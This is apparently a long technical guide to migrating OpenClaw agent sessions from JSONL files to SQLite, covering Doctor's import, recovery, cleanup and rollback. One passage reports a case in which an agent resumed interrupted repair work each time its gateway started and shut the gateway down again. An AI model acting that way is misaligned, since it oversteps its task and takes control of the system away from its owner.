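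An upgrade with several gigabytes of history may take a long time. Version 2026.8.1 included a fix for long histories that used up the program's memory during migration, and a progress display for people who run Doctor in a terminal. According to the October documentation, Doctor also prints a line every ten seconds during long database checks before a schema migration. If the user presses Ctrl+C during such a check, Doctor finishes any repair it has begun and then stops, and the user has to run it again to complete the upgrade.

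The number of conversations can rise during the import. According to the October documentation, Doctor also looks for transcripts missing from the index, like the 153 in the installation Long described. It identifies each session from the header inside the file and imports it as an archived session if it is clear which agent the conversation belonged to.

Some JSONL files may also stay in the `sessions/` folder after a successful import. If a plugin still has to migrate its own data, Doctor keeps the files that the plugin may need and prints a warning. It archives them once the plugin has finished. The October documentation treats the session import as complete even while these files remain, and Doctor exits successfully if it has only warnings.

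The archived files should stay unchanged. Doctor records an archived index's size, modification time, content hash and file identity on the disk. Saving the index in a text editor, even without changes, alters the modification time, and Doctor may then reject the file. Anyone who wants to read the old files should open a copy.

### Starting the Gateway before the import

If the parent skips Doctor and starts the Gateway straight after installing OpenClaw, the result depends on the release.

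According to OpenClaw's documentation of 8 September 2026, the Gateway imported nothing and did not become ready until someone ran Doctor. According to the maintenance page from late October, however, the Gateway uses Doctor's code to migrate the legacy files at startup and only then checks whether it is ready.

Version 2026.8.1 almost certainly refuses to start if old sessions have not been imported. Its list of changes includes a clean exit "when startup migrations refuse readiness", and the notes for v2026.8.2 mention updates in which session migration "still blocks startup". Both statements would also fit a version that tries to import sessions at startup, but the September documentation, which appeared within two weeks of the 2.0 release, rules that out. The "startup migrations" in the list of changes were therefore probably changes to other data, such as database schemas.

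The documentation began describing the import at startup between 10 September and 25 October. The October page mentions release 2026.9.5, so its text is at least as recent as that release, but OpenClaw does not say which release introduced the import. Version 2026.9.37, whose code dates from the end of September, may or may not import old sessions at startup.

On 25 October, OpenClaw's *Session state on disk* still stated that Gateway startup does not import the old files, in a sentence unchanged from the September version. This page is probably out of date on this point, because the maintenance page describes the new procedure in detail, including what happens when it fails.

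The change is smaller than it looks because Doctor is still the only part of OpenClaw that converts old files, as the developers' database-first plan requires. The Gateway calls Doctor's code, then reads only SQLite. This lets an unattended server import its old sessions without anyone typing a command.

If a crash has truncated `sessions.json`, Doctor does not import its sessions and leaves the index and transcripts where they are. The Gateway then fails to become ready at every start until somebody repairs the index.

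Running `doctor --fix` before the first start is safe with either behavior. Anyone who wants a dry run on a recent release has to keep the Gateway off until the dry run is done. If the computer restarts before then, the background service may start and import everything.

### A check with 120 sessions

In this invented example, an agent's `sessions.json` lists 120 sessions, but only 119 transcripts exist because the file for session 17 is missing. Each transcript has 50 events, so there are 119 × 50 = 5,950 events in total.

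The parent first runs `dry-run`, which reads the files and reports that the transcript for session 17 is missing. The parent can then look for the file in older backups and, if one has it, restore it before the import. If none does, the conversation was lost before the upgrade, and Doctor can at most carry over its index entry.

The parent then starts the import. Doctor writes the events to SQLite, but session 88 ends up with 48 instead of 50. Doctor compares the counts before archiving anything, so it finds the mismatch and leaves the original files in place. After the parent fixes the problem, a second import succeeds.

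The three read-only modes would show roughly this:

| Mode | Before the import | After the failed import | After the successful import |
|---|---|---|---|
| `inspect` | 0 sessions, 0 events | 120 sessions, 5,948 events | 120 sessions, 5,950 events |
| `dry-run` | 120 entries, 5,950 events, one missing file | 120 entries, 5,950 events, one missing file | no targets |
| `validate` | sessions missing from SQLite | different event count in session 88 | no targets |

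The table assumes that Doctor keeps session 17 as a session without messages. If it skipped the entry, `inspect` would count 119.

After the failed import, `inspect` alone would not reveal the problem, because a count of 5,948 looks normal unless the parent has the total from the dry run. `validate` finds session 88 but could miss session 17, because neither side has events to compare. A missing transcript is therefore easiest to catch before the import.

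After a successful import, `validate` has no targets because Doctor has moved the legacy files to the archive. This can look like a failure, and a mistyped path produces the same result. `inspect` shows whether the sessions were imported because it reads SQLite rather than the legacy files.

OpenClaw also changed the rules for a mismatch between September and late October. In September, `validate` compared the number of events. By late October it also compared their contents, and it accepted extra events in SQLite:

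| Legacy transcript | SQLite | September | Late October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 events | 48 of them | fails | fails |
| 50 events | the same 50 and 3 newer ones | fails | passes |
| 50 events | 50, one with different text | passes | fails |

The October rules suit real use better. If the parent continues a conversation after the import and later has the old transcript restored, SQLite should have more events than the file. A simple count would have missed an altered message. Doctor makes an exception for certain headings that it rewrites during the import.

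### Opening an old conversation

A successful health check is weak evidence that the old conversations were imported, because in v2026.8.1 health checks and the list of agents became available before the Gateway had finished some optional plugin and migration work.

A better test is to open the school-trip conversation in the browser app and scroll up to its first message. If that message loads, the Gateway can read the older events too.

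The parent should then continue the conversation by asking the agent to repeat the parent's previous message without using any tools. If it can, the Gateway has passed the old transcript to the model. Asking which day the trip is would be a poor test, because the agent could find the answer in the inbox or in its separate memory.

In the invented example, `inspect` should now count at least 5,952 events, the earlier 5,950 plus the new question and its answer. The new messages should still be there after the Gateway restarts.

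A second message, this time from Telegram, tests whether the Gateway connects the Telegram chat to its old transcript. If the message opens an empty conversation although the old one is visible in the browser, the transcript was imported but that connection is missing.

If there are many sessions, the parent can test the longest conversation and at least one from each agent. A Telegram topic is also worth opening, because the old transcripts for topics had different file names. The hourly email check should also run once to test whether OpenClaw can create a new session.

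### Why the database grows, and what `compact` does

The new database can be larger than the JSONL files it replaces, which contain little besides the text of their events. SQLite also stores indexes, which let it find an event without searching the whole table, and OpenClaw adds tables such as the list of events on the active branch. The agent database includes memory and sign-in data that were never in the transcripts.

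SQLite divides its file into pages, usually of 4,096 bytes, and some pages are only partly full. When a user deletes a conversation, SQLite marks that conversation's pages as free but does not necessarily shrink the file.

Suppose the parent deletes 2 GB of conversations from a 5 GB database. The file can still take up 5 GB, with about 488,000 free pages inside it. SQLite will use those pages for new messages before it makes the file any larger. If the parent needs the disk space for something else, `compact` can reduce the file to about 3 GB.

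It does this with a full `VACUUM`, which leaves out the free pages and fills the remaining ones more tightly. The agent databases and the shared state database have separate commands:

```
openclaw gateway stop
openclaw backup create --verify
openclaw doctor --session-sqlite compact --session-sqlite-all-agents
openclaw doctor --state-sqlite compact --json
openclaw gateway start
```

Both need temporary disk space, and neither deletes conversations. They don't work on a database with an old schema, so `doctor --fix` has to run first. The shared database rarely needs compacting after a session import, because the transcripts are in the agent databases.

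`compact` also changes SQLite's `auto_vacuum` setting to `INCREMENTAL`, so OpenClaw's routine maintenance can return pages freed by later deletions to the disk in small batches. Older databases may have the setting at `NONE`, which prevents this. An ordinary `VACUUM` shrinks such a file once but does not change the setting.

By late October, normal updates made this change automatically, once for each database that needed it. If there is too little disk space, the updater postpones the change and prints the command to run later. If an integrity check fails, the updater reports the whole update as failed and does not restart the Gateway. People who install a recent release with `openclaw update` should therefore seldom need to run `compact` unless they delete a large part of their history.

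### When to run update cleanup

OpenClaw keeps the archived legacy files, 4 GB in the earlier example, so that it can restore the old transcripts for a file-backed release. Version 2026.8.2 introduced a command that removes them:

```
openclaw update cleanup --dry-run
openclaw gateway stop
openclaw update cleanup
openclaw gateway start
```

The first line lists what OpenClaw kept, and it can run while the Gateway is on. Before the actual cleanup, the parent must stop the Gateway and close every other program that is reading the databases. Even a program that only reads a database can change the files next to it, and the cleanup may then fail its own checks.

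The cleanup permanently deletes the archived originals, so OpenClaw can no longer restore them for an older release. It does not affect the conversations in SQLite or the parent's own backups.

It makes sense to wait a few weeks before cleaning up the old files, so that every regular scheduled job will have run and people will have returned to most of their active conversations. If the old files take up only 40 MB, there is little reason to hurry. If the disk is nearly full, the parent can clean up sooner, provided the cold copy on the other disk is still readable.

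Privacy is another reason not to keep the originals forever. If the parent deletes a conversation in the new release, its old transcript may remain in the archive as plain text. It may also remain in the cold copy, which `update cleanup` does not remove.

Deleting the archive by hand is a bad way to save space. According to the October documentation, this erases any history that existed only in those files, and Doctor keeps warning about the missing originals. `update cleanup` records what it removes, can resume after an interruption, and keeps files that Doctor has marked as protected because of an unresolved conflict.

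## When the import fails or conversations are missing

A failed import rarely destroys conversations, because Doctor keeps the old files. A hurried repair is more dangerous, because the parent may delete the only good copy by removing an old index that an error mentions or clearing out a folder of leftover transcripts.

OpenClaw's *updates and rollbacks*, an undated help page, starts with three status commands for a Gateway that is down after an update:

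```
openclaw status --all
openclaw update status --json
openclaw gateway status --deep
```

The first shows whether the restart after an update is still pending or has failed, and gives the next command to run. Some errors have nothing to do with sessions, so importing the conversations again will not fix them. `plugin load failed` means that a plugin's files are damaged, and a 401 error from a model provider usually points to an old sign-in.

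Where no other date or release appears below, the behavior is that of OpenClaw's maintenance page from late October 2026.

### The Gateway does not become ready

If the Gateway asks for `doctor --fix` at every start, even after the parent has run it, the old index may be unreadable. Doctor cannot import a `sessions.json` that is not valid JSON. This test prints nothing if the file is valid and otherwise shows an error:

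```
node -e 'JSON.parse(require("fs").readFileSync(process.argv[1], "utf8"))' \
  ~/.openclaw/agents/main/sessions/sessions.json
```

The first safe step is to stop the Gateway and copy the damaged index to another folder. The parent can then restore the index from the backup and run Doctor again. An index from last week will lack this week's sessions, but Doctor also looks for transcripts missing from the index, so those sessions' messages should still reach SQLite.

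A full disk can stop the import as well. SQLite's usual message is "database or disk is full", and `df -h` shows which volume has run out. Suppose the parent's server has 60 GB free on its main disk but keeps `/tmp` in 2 GB of memory. The temporary database for 4 GB of history does not fit there. Doctor can use a folder on the main disk instead:

```
mkdir -m 700 ~/import-tmp
TMPDIR=~/import-tmp openclaw doctor --fix
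```

If the updater only reports that it has postponed compaction for lack of space, the import has not failed and the update continues.

Doctor also refuses an old file that has a second hard link. Its message gives the path and a link count, `nlink`, above 1. After a backup, the parent can replace the file with an independent copy:

```
cd ~/.openclaw/agents/main/sessions
cp -p sessions.json sessions.json.new
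cmp sessions.json sessions.json.new && mv sessions.json.new sessions.json
```

This is only for files that Doctor has not yet processed. If an earlier import was interrupted or the file is already in the archive, the parent should run `recover` first, because Doctor has recorded the original file's identity and may reject a copy.

Two similar errors need different responses, according to OpenClaw's undated integrity page. "Undergoing offline maintenance" means another process, such as a Doctor command in a second terminal, is holding the stored state. The parent should let that process finish. "Internal state ownership error" means the current command has lost its claim on the state, and the parent can run the command again.

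An agent that doesn't respond may just be slow to start. According to the same page, the Gateway waits five seconds for its agents' databases and then starts without the slow ones. Until an agent is ready, requests to it get a 503 error with an instruction to retry after a second, and the readiness report lists the agent under `agentDatabases`. If the business agent answers and the family agent does not, it is worth waiting for the database check to finish before repairing anything. A confirmed database failure, by contrast, makes the readiness check fail.

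### Some conversations are missing

The first step is to check whether the conversation is in SQLite. If the totals from `inspect` match those the parent saved from the dry run, the import probably worked and the conversation is somewhere else in the app. Transcripts that were missing from the old index come back as archived sessions, so they may not appear in the normal list.

If the count is zero, Doctor and the Gateway may be using different state directories. `openclaw gateway status --deep` helps compare the two installations. Since v2026.9.1, some setup commands stop when OpenClaw can confirm that the directories differ.

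Two files can also begin with the same session id. Suppose the parent copied the school-trip transcript as a precaution and then used both versions, and the agent answered "Thursday" in one and "Friday" in the other. Doctor cannot determine which continuation is the real one, so it keeps both files in a protected archive and reports the conflict without merging them. A single renamed file causes only a warning, because Doctor takes the id from the file's header.

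The parent should copy both files to another folder and compare them there. If one contains all of the other, the longer file is the better candidate. OpenClaw's instructions for correcting an archived original are to move it back with the `restore` mode, edit it, and run Doctor again.

Single messages can be missing too. For an old transcript with 50 events, Doctor does the following:

| Events in SQLite | Doctor's action |
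|---|---|
| all 50 and 3 newer ones | archives the old file as superseded |
| the first 48 | imports events 49 and 50, then checks again |
| all except event 20 | leaves the old file in place and names the missing event |

Adding events to the end does not change the earlier ones. A gap in the middle could come from damage or a later edit, so the parent has to compare the transcript with a verified backup, put a corrected file at the path Doctor reports, and run `recover`.

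A zero-byte transcript may have older copies beside it, with names ending in `.jsonl.bak-<pid>-<timestamp>`. Doctor compares the largest copy with the stored session and imports any missing final events. It archives the empty file only if SQLite covers every backup copy, so the parent should leave these copies where they are.

If the conversation is visible in the browser but a message from its Telegram topic opens an empty one, the link between the topic and the conversation is missing. According to a later OpenClaw page, Doctor no longer reads several Telegram files from before July 2026, including those with topic names and thread bindings. Users who still need them have to restore a complete backup from before the update, run `doctor --fix` on 2026.9.5 and only then install a newer release.

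### Doctor repeats the same warning

A warning that returns after every repair often concerns the archived originals, not the conversations in current use. For example, Doctor may be keeping old transcripts because a plugin hasn't finished its migration. If the plugin is enabled but temporarily unavailable, the warning stays until the plugin can run and finish migrating. If the plugin is no longer needed, disabling or uninstalling it lets Doctor release the files at the next repair.

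The code `historical_transcript_deferred` can mean that an archived index no longer matches Doctor's receipt for it. The receipt contains the index's size, modification time and content hash, along with the operating system's numbers for the device and for the file on that device (the inode). A copy of the index has the same contents but normally a different inode.

Applied to five situations, OpenClaw's rules give these results:

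| Archived index | What differs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| same file after the disk is mounted again | device number | accepted automatically |
| exact copy on the same disk, old modification time | inode | `recover` can accept it |
| exact copy on the same disk, new modification time | inode and time | still deferred |
| exact copy on a new disk | device number and inode | still deferred |
| edited file | contents and usually more | still deferred |

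The `-p` option of `cp` matters because it keeps the old modification time. Moving the installation to a new computer may leave a permanent warning even if the copy is identical byte for byte.

The warning alone does not mean SQLite is damaged. If all the expected conversations are there, the parent can ignore the warning. If some are missing, the parent should keep the archive and the folder `session-sqlite-migration-runs`, make a verified backup, and include the warning and the output of `inspect` when asking for help. Editing the receipt to silence the warning would remove evidence that Doctor needs.

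The warning can also appear long after the change that caused it. Version 2026.9.5 added a search for old archives that checks these receipts, so a file the parent copied in August may not cause a warning until late September.

Repeated imports can leave several archived copies of one transcript. Doctor keeps one and retires identical duplicates, but protects copies that differ. Its summary shows at most five examples, and `dry-run` with `--session-sqlite-all-agents --json` lists them all.

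### Using `recover` after a failed import

`recover` is for an import that failed after Doctor began moving files. If Doctor stopped earlier, the originals are still in place, and the parent only has to fix the cause and import again.

Take the agent with 119 transcripts. Doctor has copied them all to SQLite and archived 40 when a disk error stops it. The Gateway has to stay off, because `recover` fails if it is running. The parent runs:

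```
openclaw doctor --session-sqlite recover --session-sqlite-all-agents --github-issue
```

Doctor then works through these steps:

1. It takes the same lock as a starting Gateway.
2. It finds the manifest of the latest failed import.
3. It moves the 40 archived transcripts back to the paths in the manifest. It leaves files from other imports alone.
4. It compares the old sessions with SQLite and deals with leftover transcripts. If SQLite already has all the events in a file, Doctor archives the file again.
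5. If problems remain, it writes a report in two files, ending in `.failure.md` and `.failure.json`.

If no problems remain, running the command again is harmless, and Doctor writes no report and opens no GitHub issue. If a report names a cause, the parent can fix it, run `doctor --fix`, and check the result with `inspect` before starting the Gateway.

According to OpenClaw's documentation, the Gateway still reads only SQLite after a recovery, so moving the transcripts back does not return the agent to file storage.

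The `--github-issue` option can turn the report into a public issue in OpenClaw's repository. The issue includes the import's ID, the time of the failure, the affected target and the error. It leaves out conversation text, passwords and other secrets, raw environment variables (which often contain API keys), and a full copy of the configuration.

Doctor prompts for confirmation before it publishes the issue. In a script, it publishes only with `--yes`. Reading the report first is still sensible because a file path can reveal a user's name. Attaching the raw manifests or a transcript to the issue afterwards could expose the private details this check is meant to catch.

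If the connection breaks while Doctor is sending the issue, Doctor does not try again. It keeps a private marker and uses it on a later run to check whether the issue exists, which prevents duplicates.

### A damaged database

SQLite usually reports a damaged file with the message "database disk image is malformed." An error about a newer schema doesn't necessarily mean the database is damaged. Before trying any repair, the parent should stop the Gateway, then copy the database and the files beside it that share its name.

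OpenClaw can quarantine a damaged database, which means refusing to use it. According to the July documentation, OpenClaw stores quarantine decisions in a separate file, `openclaw-quarantine.sqlite`, so that they survive damage to the database itself. Restarting the Gateway doesn't lift the quarantine. The database must first pass a full check, according to the later integrity page.

The ordinary check before a schema migration may miss an index that disagrees with its table. Doctor's `--full-integrity-check` option looks for this too, but takes longer.

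`recover` also handles damaged databases, but only when there is no failed import to repair. For the family agent, the command is:

```
openclaw doctor --session-sqlite recover --session-sqlite-agent main
```

Doctor first makes a temporary copy of the database and its companion files. SQLite can undo a half-finished transaction in this copy, and Doctor then checks the database's structure, its indexes and the links between tables. During the inspection it does not touch the originals. What it does next depends on the result:

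| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| damage in a required index | tries to repair the index in place |
| wrong schema or owner, a read error or a failed index repair | leaves the database in place and reports the problem |
| other confirmed damage, or companion files without a database | renames the whole set with the ending `.corrupt-<timestamp>` |

An index can be repaired because it only helps SQLite find data stored in a table. If a page of the table itself is unreadable, the messages on that page may exist nowhere else.

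Doctor renames the files together because each may hold part of the same history. Besides the WAL, there may be a rollback journal, which SQLite uses to undo an unfinished change. If Doctor moved only the main file, the damaged database would lose its newest changes, and a new database could end up next to the old WAL. If one of the renames fails, Doctor moves the others back.

After the rename, the agent has no database at its normal path. The parent should restore a verified backup before starting the Gateway, which might otherwise begin with an empty history. If the backup is from Sunday and the damage is discovered on Wednesday, three days of messages exist only in the `.corrupt` files. The `.recover` command in SQLite's command-line program may extract some of them, and it should be run on a copy of the files. Conversations from before the upgrade can also be recovered from the archived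 JSONL files, unless the parent has already deleted them.

Software bugs can cause this kind of damage, as can a failing disk. Tailscale, a networking company, says it and SQLite's developers traced real cases of corruption to a data race in WAL mode. This appears to be the fault that Sverre said had never been seen outside a special test. If so, the risk was less theoretical than Sverre's account suggests, but OpenClaw 2.0 no longer opens its databases with vulnerable versions of SQLite.

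Not every warning about corruption was correct. Before v2026.9.1, Doctor could report a damaged transcript because of harmless records left by old heartbeat runs.

### Problems that users reported

OpenClaw's release notes briefly describe several failures and link to the reports and fixes. They seldom describe the user's installation, and they can't be used to estimate how many people had the same problem.

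In one failure, the updater reported that an upgrade to v2026.8.1 had succeeded, even though an incomplete session migration kept the Gateway from starting. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.2* links the fix, #134228, to report #134206. After the fix, the updater stopped with a clear error, which alerted users that the import was unfinished but did not complete it for them.

The same release also fixed a fault in which Doctor's open database connections blocked the Gateway after an import (repair #134429). A user could have mistaken this for missing history and imported everything again, although the conversations were already in SQLite.

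In a third failure, identical events in old sessions blocked the transcript import itself until repair #134568, according to OpenClaw's *v2026.9.1*. It is unclear whether one transcript contained the same event twice or the event was already in the database. In either case, after the repair the user did not have to remove anything from the transcript.

*When your agent becomes the thing you need to debug* (claudenews, 2026) comments on an agent upgrade that may be a real example of the trouble with copied files. The migration rejected files that the owner had copied back byte for byte, because their inodes had changed. The agent also resumed its interrupted work each time its gateway started, and shut the gateway down again. This fits OpenClaw's behavior, but it is unclear which agent and release were involved. Either way, it is a good reason not to let an agent repair the Gateway it runs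 on.

In version 2026.9.1, OpenClaw can pass a cleaned-up error record to a coding agent such as Codex or Claude Code after some failed updates. The agent may investigate, but the handover does not authorize it to repeat the update, repair the state or restart the Gateway.

### What later releases repaired

The releases from August and September removed these faults:

| Fault | Repaired in |
|---|---|
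| Gateway crashed repeatedly during an agent database migration (#115631) | v2026.8.1 |
| a migration process that had died kept the Gateway from starting (#114718) | v2026.8.1 |
| updater reported success after an incomplete session migration (#134228) | v2026.8.2 |
| Doctor's own connections blocked the Gateway (#134429) | v2026.8.2 |
| identical old events stopped the import (#134568) | v2026.9.1 |
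| old heartbeat records caused false corruption warnings (#134765) | v2026.9.1 |
| a rejected repair of a schema 17 database was not fully undone (#134272) | v2026.9.1 |
| Doctor could lose its claim on the state during long checks (#134880) | v2026.9.1 |
| a harmless migration warning could keep the Gateway from starting (#135713) | v2026.9.1 |

The first two entries come from OpenClaw's list of fixes for v2026.8.1. Those problems probably affected people who had installed a beta, because no earlier stable release stored sessions in SQLite.

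Schema 17 is the last layout before the two migrations that require the Gateway to be off, so a database with this schema could have come from a test build or from an upgrade that stopped halfway. Version 2026.8.2 added a repair for supported databases with schema 17, and version 2026.9.1 ensured that a rejected attempt left no partial changes.

Later changes made old files less likely to block a working installation. In September, OpenClaw's `recover` prepared a failure report whenever it repaired an import, but by late October it did so only if problems remained. Doctor could also import old history into a database that already contained newer conversations, even when the earlier recovery records were unreadable. If some files conflicted, Doctor could set them aside and let the Gateway continue using SQLite.

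Users who upgrade to 2026.11.3 now should not run into the faults in the table. The extended-stable release, 2026.9.37, should include the same fixes. A damaged index, two different transcripts with the same id, or a full disk can still cause problems, because these faults are in the user's files or computer.

The updater fix in v2026.8.2 may not help with the first upgrade from v2026.7.1, because the installed updater runs first and follows its own version's rules. That updater's success message is therefore no substitute for checking the counts with `inspect`.

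In a later set of release notes, OpenClaw wrote that the original Discord upgrade report, #138342, "remains unresolved", although it had added a check of the installed Gateway's recorded paths before local configuration changes. The notes do not connect the report to missing conversations.

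## Returning to an older release

Suppose the parent has upgraded from v2026.7.1 to 2026.11.3, and two weeks later an important plugin still does not work. The command `npm install -g openclaw@2026.7.1` reinstalls the old program within a minute, but it does not change `~/.openclaw`, and the old program cannot use the data now stored there.

The conversations are no longer where v2026.7.1 looks for them, because Doctor has moved the legacy files to an archive.

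The upgrade also changes the databases, which v2026.7.1 needs for data other than sessions. That release supports only schema 1, but the upgrade moves the agent database to schema 24 or higher. OpenClaw's *State schema history*, an undated page from autumn 2026, shows that the shared state database went from schema 1 to 15 in v2026.8.1 alone. The old Gateway therefore stops with a "newer schema version" error, even if the transcripts are back in place.

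Users can get the same error without meaning to downgrade if a second, older installation starts the Gateway. OpenClaw tells users in its later integrity documentation to check the installation path in the error, because two installations can report the same version number but support different schemas.

### Which instructions apply to which release

Pogorelec told users to restore the archived transcripts before returning to a file-backed release. In July, OpenClaw wrote that every release through v2026.7.1 used schema 1 and could not open the migrated databases. Both are right about v2026.7.1, but Pogorelec addresses only the files and OpenClaw only the databases.

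A newer schema should not stop releases older than v2026.5.30-beta.1, so "every release" is too broad. According to the later OpenClaw history, schema 1 first appeared in that version. Earlier releases had neither of the two databases.

| Older release | Reads sessions from | Can it use the databases from 2.0? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| before v2026.5.30-beta.1 | legacy files | it probably ignores them | transcripts, old configuration and sign-ins |
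| v2026.6.1 to v2026.7.1, and v2026.7.35 | legacy files | no | transcripts and the databases from before the update |
| v2026.7.2 betas | agent database | no | a backup made with that beta |
| v2026.8.1 and later | agent database | only if it supports their schemas | a compatible database or a matching backup |

Restoring the transcripts alone is not enough to return to any release from v2026.6.1 to v2026.7.1. It might be enough for a release from April, judging by the schema history. An April release could still reject the newer configuration, and the parent would probably have to sign in again because the current sign-ins are in SQLite.

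OpenClaw v2026.8.1 and later cannot use restored JSONL transcripts as live storage. Anyone returning from v2026.9.7 to v2026.8.1 needs a database with schema 19.

### Three conversations after a restore

Suppose the parent has three conversations. They finished the one about the school trip before the import. They started the sign-up page before the import and continued it afterwards, and they began a packing list only after the import. The numbers are invented:

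| Conversation | Events in SQLite | Events in the restored file | What the older release can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| school trip | 50 | 50 | the whole conversation (inferred) |
| sign-up page | 42 | 30 | the first 30 events (inferred) |
| packing list | 20 | no file | nothing (documented) |

The last column assumes that the older release can start at all.

The limit that OpenClaw and Open Source For You both described in September applies to the packing list. The other two results follow from how the import works. The new release adds messages only to SQLite, so the restored file for the sign-up page lacks any messages added after the import.

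The old agent would have no record of those 12 later events. If the parent asked for an allergies field in one of them, the field may already be on the page.

Before returning to the older release, the parent can download the newer conversations from the browser app, which had this feature by v2026.9.1. That release will not treat the downloaded text as a session, but the agent can read it as an ordinary file.

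### What `restore` does

The command has to come from the new release, because v2026.7.1 has no `restore` mode for SQLite imports:

```
openclaw gateway stop
openclaw doctor --session-sqlite restore --session-sqlite-all-agents
```

Doctor reads the migration manifests and moves each archived file back to its original path. It does not export anything from SQLite or change the databases, according to the September maintenance documentation.

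If a file already exists at the original path, Doctor reports a conflict and does not overwrite it. Several manifests can also list separate archived files for the same path, for instance after repeated imports. Identical copies cause no problem, and a `sessions.json` with entries can take precedence over empty ones. If two transcripts for the same path differ, Doctor does not choose between them.

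The parent has to run `restore` before `openclaw update cleanup`, which permanently deletes the archived files. After a cleanup, `restore` can only report that the files were removed intentionally. The conversations are still in SQLite, but there is no documented way to turn them back into legacy files.

Even if the parent restores the files only to look at old conversations and then stays on the new release, the files must be imported again before the Gateway can become ready.

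### Restoring the backup from before the update

For v2026.7.1, the only documented way to get the old history back is to restore a backup from before the update together with the matching release. If the parent made the cold copy described earlier and uses the standard layout, the commands are:

```
openclaw gateway stop
mv ~/.openclaw ~/.openclaw-new
tar -xzf /media/backup/openclaw-state.tar.gz -C ~
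npm install -g openclaw@2026.7.1
openclaw gateway start
```

The `mv` command keeps the new release's data in a separate folder so that old and new database files don't mix. Workspaces and agent folders outside `~/.openclaw` need to be moved the same way. Before the last command, the parent should turn off automatic updates, or OpenClaw may install the newer release again. In September, OpenClaw recommended doing this by setting `OPENCLAW_NO_AUTO_UPDATE=1` in the Gateway's environment.

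The cold copy already contains the transcripts, so `restore` is useful when the parent has only the portable archive, which omits transcripts. In that case, the parent can run `restore` before renaming the state directory and putting the backup in its place. They then copy `sessions.json` and the restored `.jsonl` files from `~/.openclaw-new` into the matching `sessions/` folders.

This gives v2026.7.1 a schema-1 database and the transcripts, so it should start and show the old conversations. OpenClaw does not document this exact combination, so the parent should keep the renamed directory until they have checked the result. The database and transcripts match best if the Gateway stayed off between the backup and the import.

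Restoring the backup loses everything since it was made, including conversations, new scheduled jobs and changed settings. It cannot take back messages the agent has sent since then, but it does erase the record of them, which can matter for jobs that run only once. If the agent sent the school a form on Tuesday and the parent restores Sunday's backup on Wednesday, the old database may still list the form as unsent, and the agent could send it again.

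Some sign-ins may also have stopped working, because a provider may have replaced the tokens since the backup.

### A separate state directory

In July, OpenClaw also suggested having the old build keep its state outside `~/.openclaw` by setting `OPENCLAW_STATE_DIR` to a different directory. The old build then creates its own schema-1 databases and does not touch the new ones.

It also starts without any conversations, sign-ins or scheduled jobs. Nothing is lost, but the parent has to set up the agent again, and it won't know about the school trip.

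A separate directory is useful for a short test, such as checking whether the plugin still works on v2026.7.1. It can also provide a temporary agent if the parent has no backup. If both installations use the same Telegram bot, the new Gateway should stay off, because the two installations could otherwise compete for the bot's messages.

Setting the variable in a terminal may not affect the background service, which has its own environment. The parent should check the state directory shown in the service's status before starting the old release.

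The parent could copy restored transcripts into the new directory, and v2026.7.1 would probably read them. However, the old index may contain full paths to the original directory, and OpenClaw does not document copying transcripts this way.

### Changing the schema by hand

The July documentation described an unsupported way to downgrade manually. The user had to compare the two layouts, remove everything added after the older one, change the schema number in both places it was recorded, and run the older release's checks.

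OpenClaw's example downgrade, from schema 11 to 9, discarded pending deliveries, temporary claims on resources, heartbeat results and the list of events on the active branch. An answer that the agent had written but not yet delivered might never reach Telegram.

Going from schema 24 to schema 1 would do far more damage. Schema 1 has no session tables, so following the same instructions would delete every conversation from the agent database.

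The shared database would also be a problem. Schema 12 removed thirteen tables, and schema 13 removed 113 columns that copied information about scheduled jobs and helper agents. An old build may need some of these, but the July instructions explain only how to remove newer parts. Somebody would have to recreate the missing tables and columns and fill them with correct data.

OpenClaw later withdrew the recipe, and its newer integrity documentation tells users not to reverse migrations with SQL or lower the version numbers. A manual downgrade now makes sense only for a developer experimenting on a disposable copy.

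The three ways back to v2026.7.1 compare as follows:

| Route | What it loses | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| matching backup from before the update | everything since the backup | the old release has to take over the real work |
| separate state directory | nothing permanently, but the old release starts without the history | a short test or a temporary agent |
| manual schema downgrade | all conversations in the agent database, if the target is schema 1 | experiments on a disposable copy |

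If v2026.7.1 is not essential, staying on the new release and repairing the plugin is usually better than any of these.

### Going back between SQLite releases

A smaller step back can be much easier. From v2026.8.1 to v2026.9.2, both schema numbers stayed the same: 19 for the agent database and 15 for the shared one. A user on v2026.9.2 could therefore ask the updater to return to v2026.9.1:

```
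openclaw update --tag 2026.9.1 --dry-run
openclaw update --tag 2026.9.1
```

If the older release can read the current data, all conversations stay in place, including those begun after the import. The updater checks compatibility and asks for confirmation. Users on the extended-stable channel also need `--channel stable` to select an ordinary stable release this way.

The updater blocks any release it identifies as unable to open the databases. In July, it could not check packages published before OpenClaw began including schema information in them, but later versions recognize stable releases through 2026.7.1. Installing a package directly with npm still skips this check, so the user discovers an incompatibility only when the old Gateway fails to start.

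During an update from 2026.9.2, OpenClaw may change the shared database before raising its schema number, so that the old updater can finish. The delay lasts at least five minutes after the update ends. During that time, an older build could pass the schema number check even though the data already has the new layout. OpenClaw warns against running older code on such a database.

### Automatic rollback after a failed update

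The updater can also undo an update automatically if the new Gateway does not start properly. It checks that the service is running on its own port, reports the expected version and is ready. It does not test whether the model can answer a message, so if the Gateway starts normally, the update counts as successful even if the agent gives useless replies.

Before restoring the old program, the updater compares the schema numbers with those from before the update. It also checks that nobody has edited the configuration since Doctor changed it. If both checks pass, it restores the previous package, service settings and configuration, then starts the old Gateway and tests it again. The update ends as `rolled-back`, and the command still returns an error code because the new version failed.

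The schemas have to be unchanged because this kind of rollback does not reverse changes to the databases. If a migration has raised the agent database from schema 23 to 24, the previous program cannot open it, so restoring that program would replace a faulty Gateway with one that cannot start. The updater therefore stops the rollback with the code `state-migrated-no-rollback`. If it cannot finish comparing the schemas, the code is `rollback-state-unverified`.

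Automatic rollback in this form probably arrived in v2026.9.3. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.3* advertises updates that "recover cleanly", and the versioning documentation dates a new system of "transactional updates" to the same release. The date is inferred because the rollback documentation does not name the release that introduced the feature.

Earlier releases partly supported returning to an older version. Version 2026.8.1 could restore a working build after some failed updates from source code. In version 2026.9.1, the updater restored the previous package if Doctor rejected a global npm update, but it left the Gateway stopped, according to that version's release notes.

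The schema histories show how seldom automatic rollback could help at first:

| Update to | Agent database | Shared state database | Schemas unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| v2026.9.3 | 19 | 15 → 16 | no |
| v2026.9.4 | 19 | 16 → 17 | no |
| v2026.9.5 | 19 → 21 | 17 | no |
| v2026.9.6 | 21 → 23 | 17 → 18 | no |
| v2026.9.7 | 23 → 24 | 18 → 19 | no |
| v2026.9.8 | 24 | 19 | yes |

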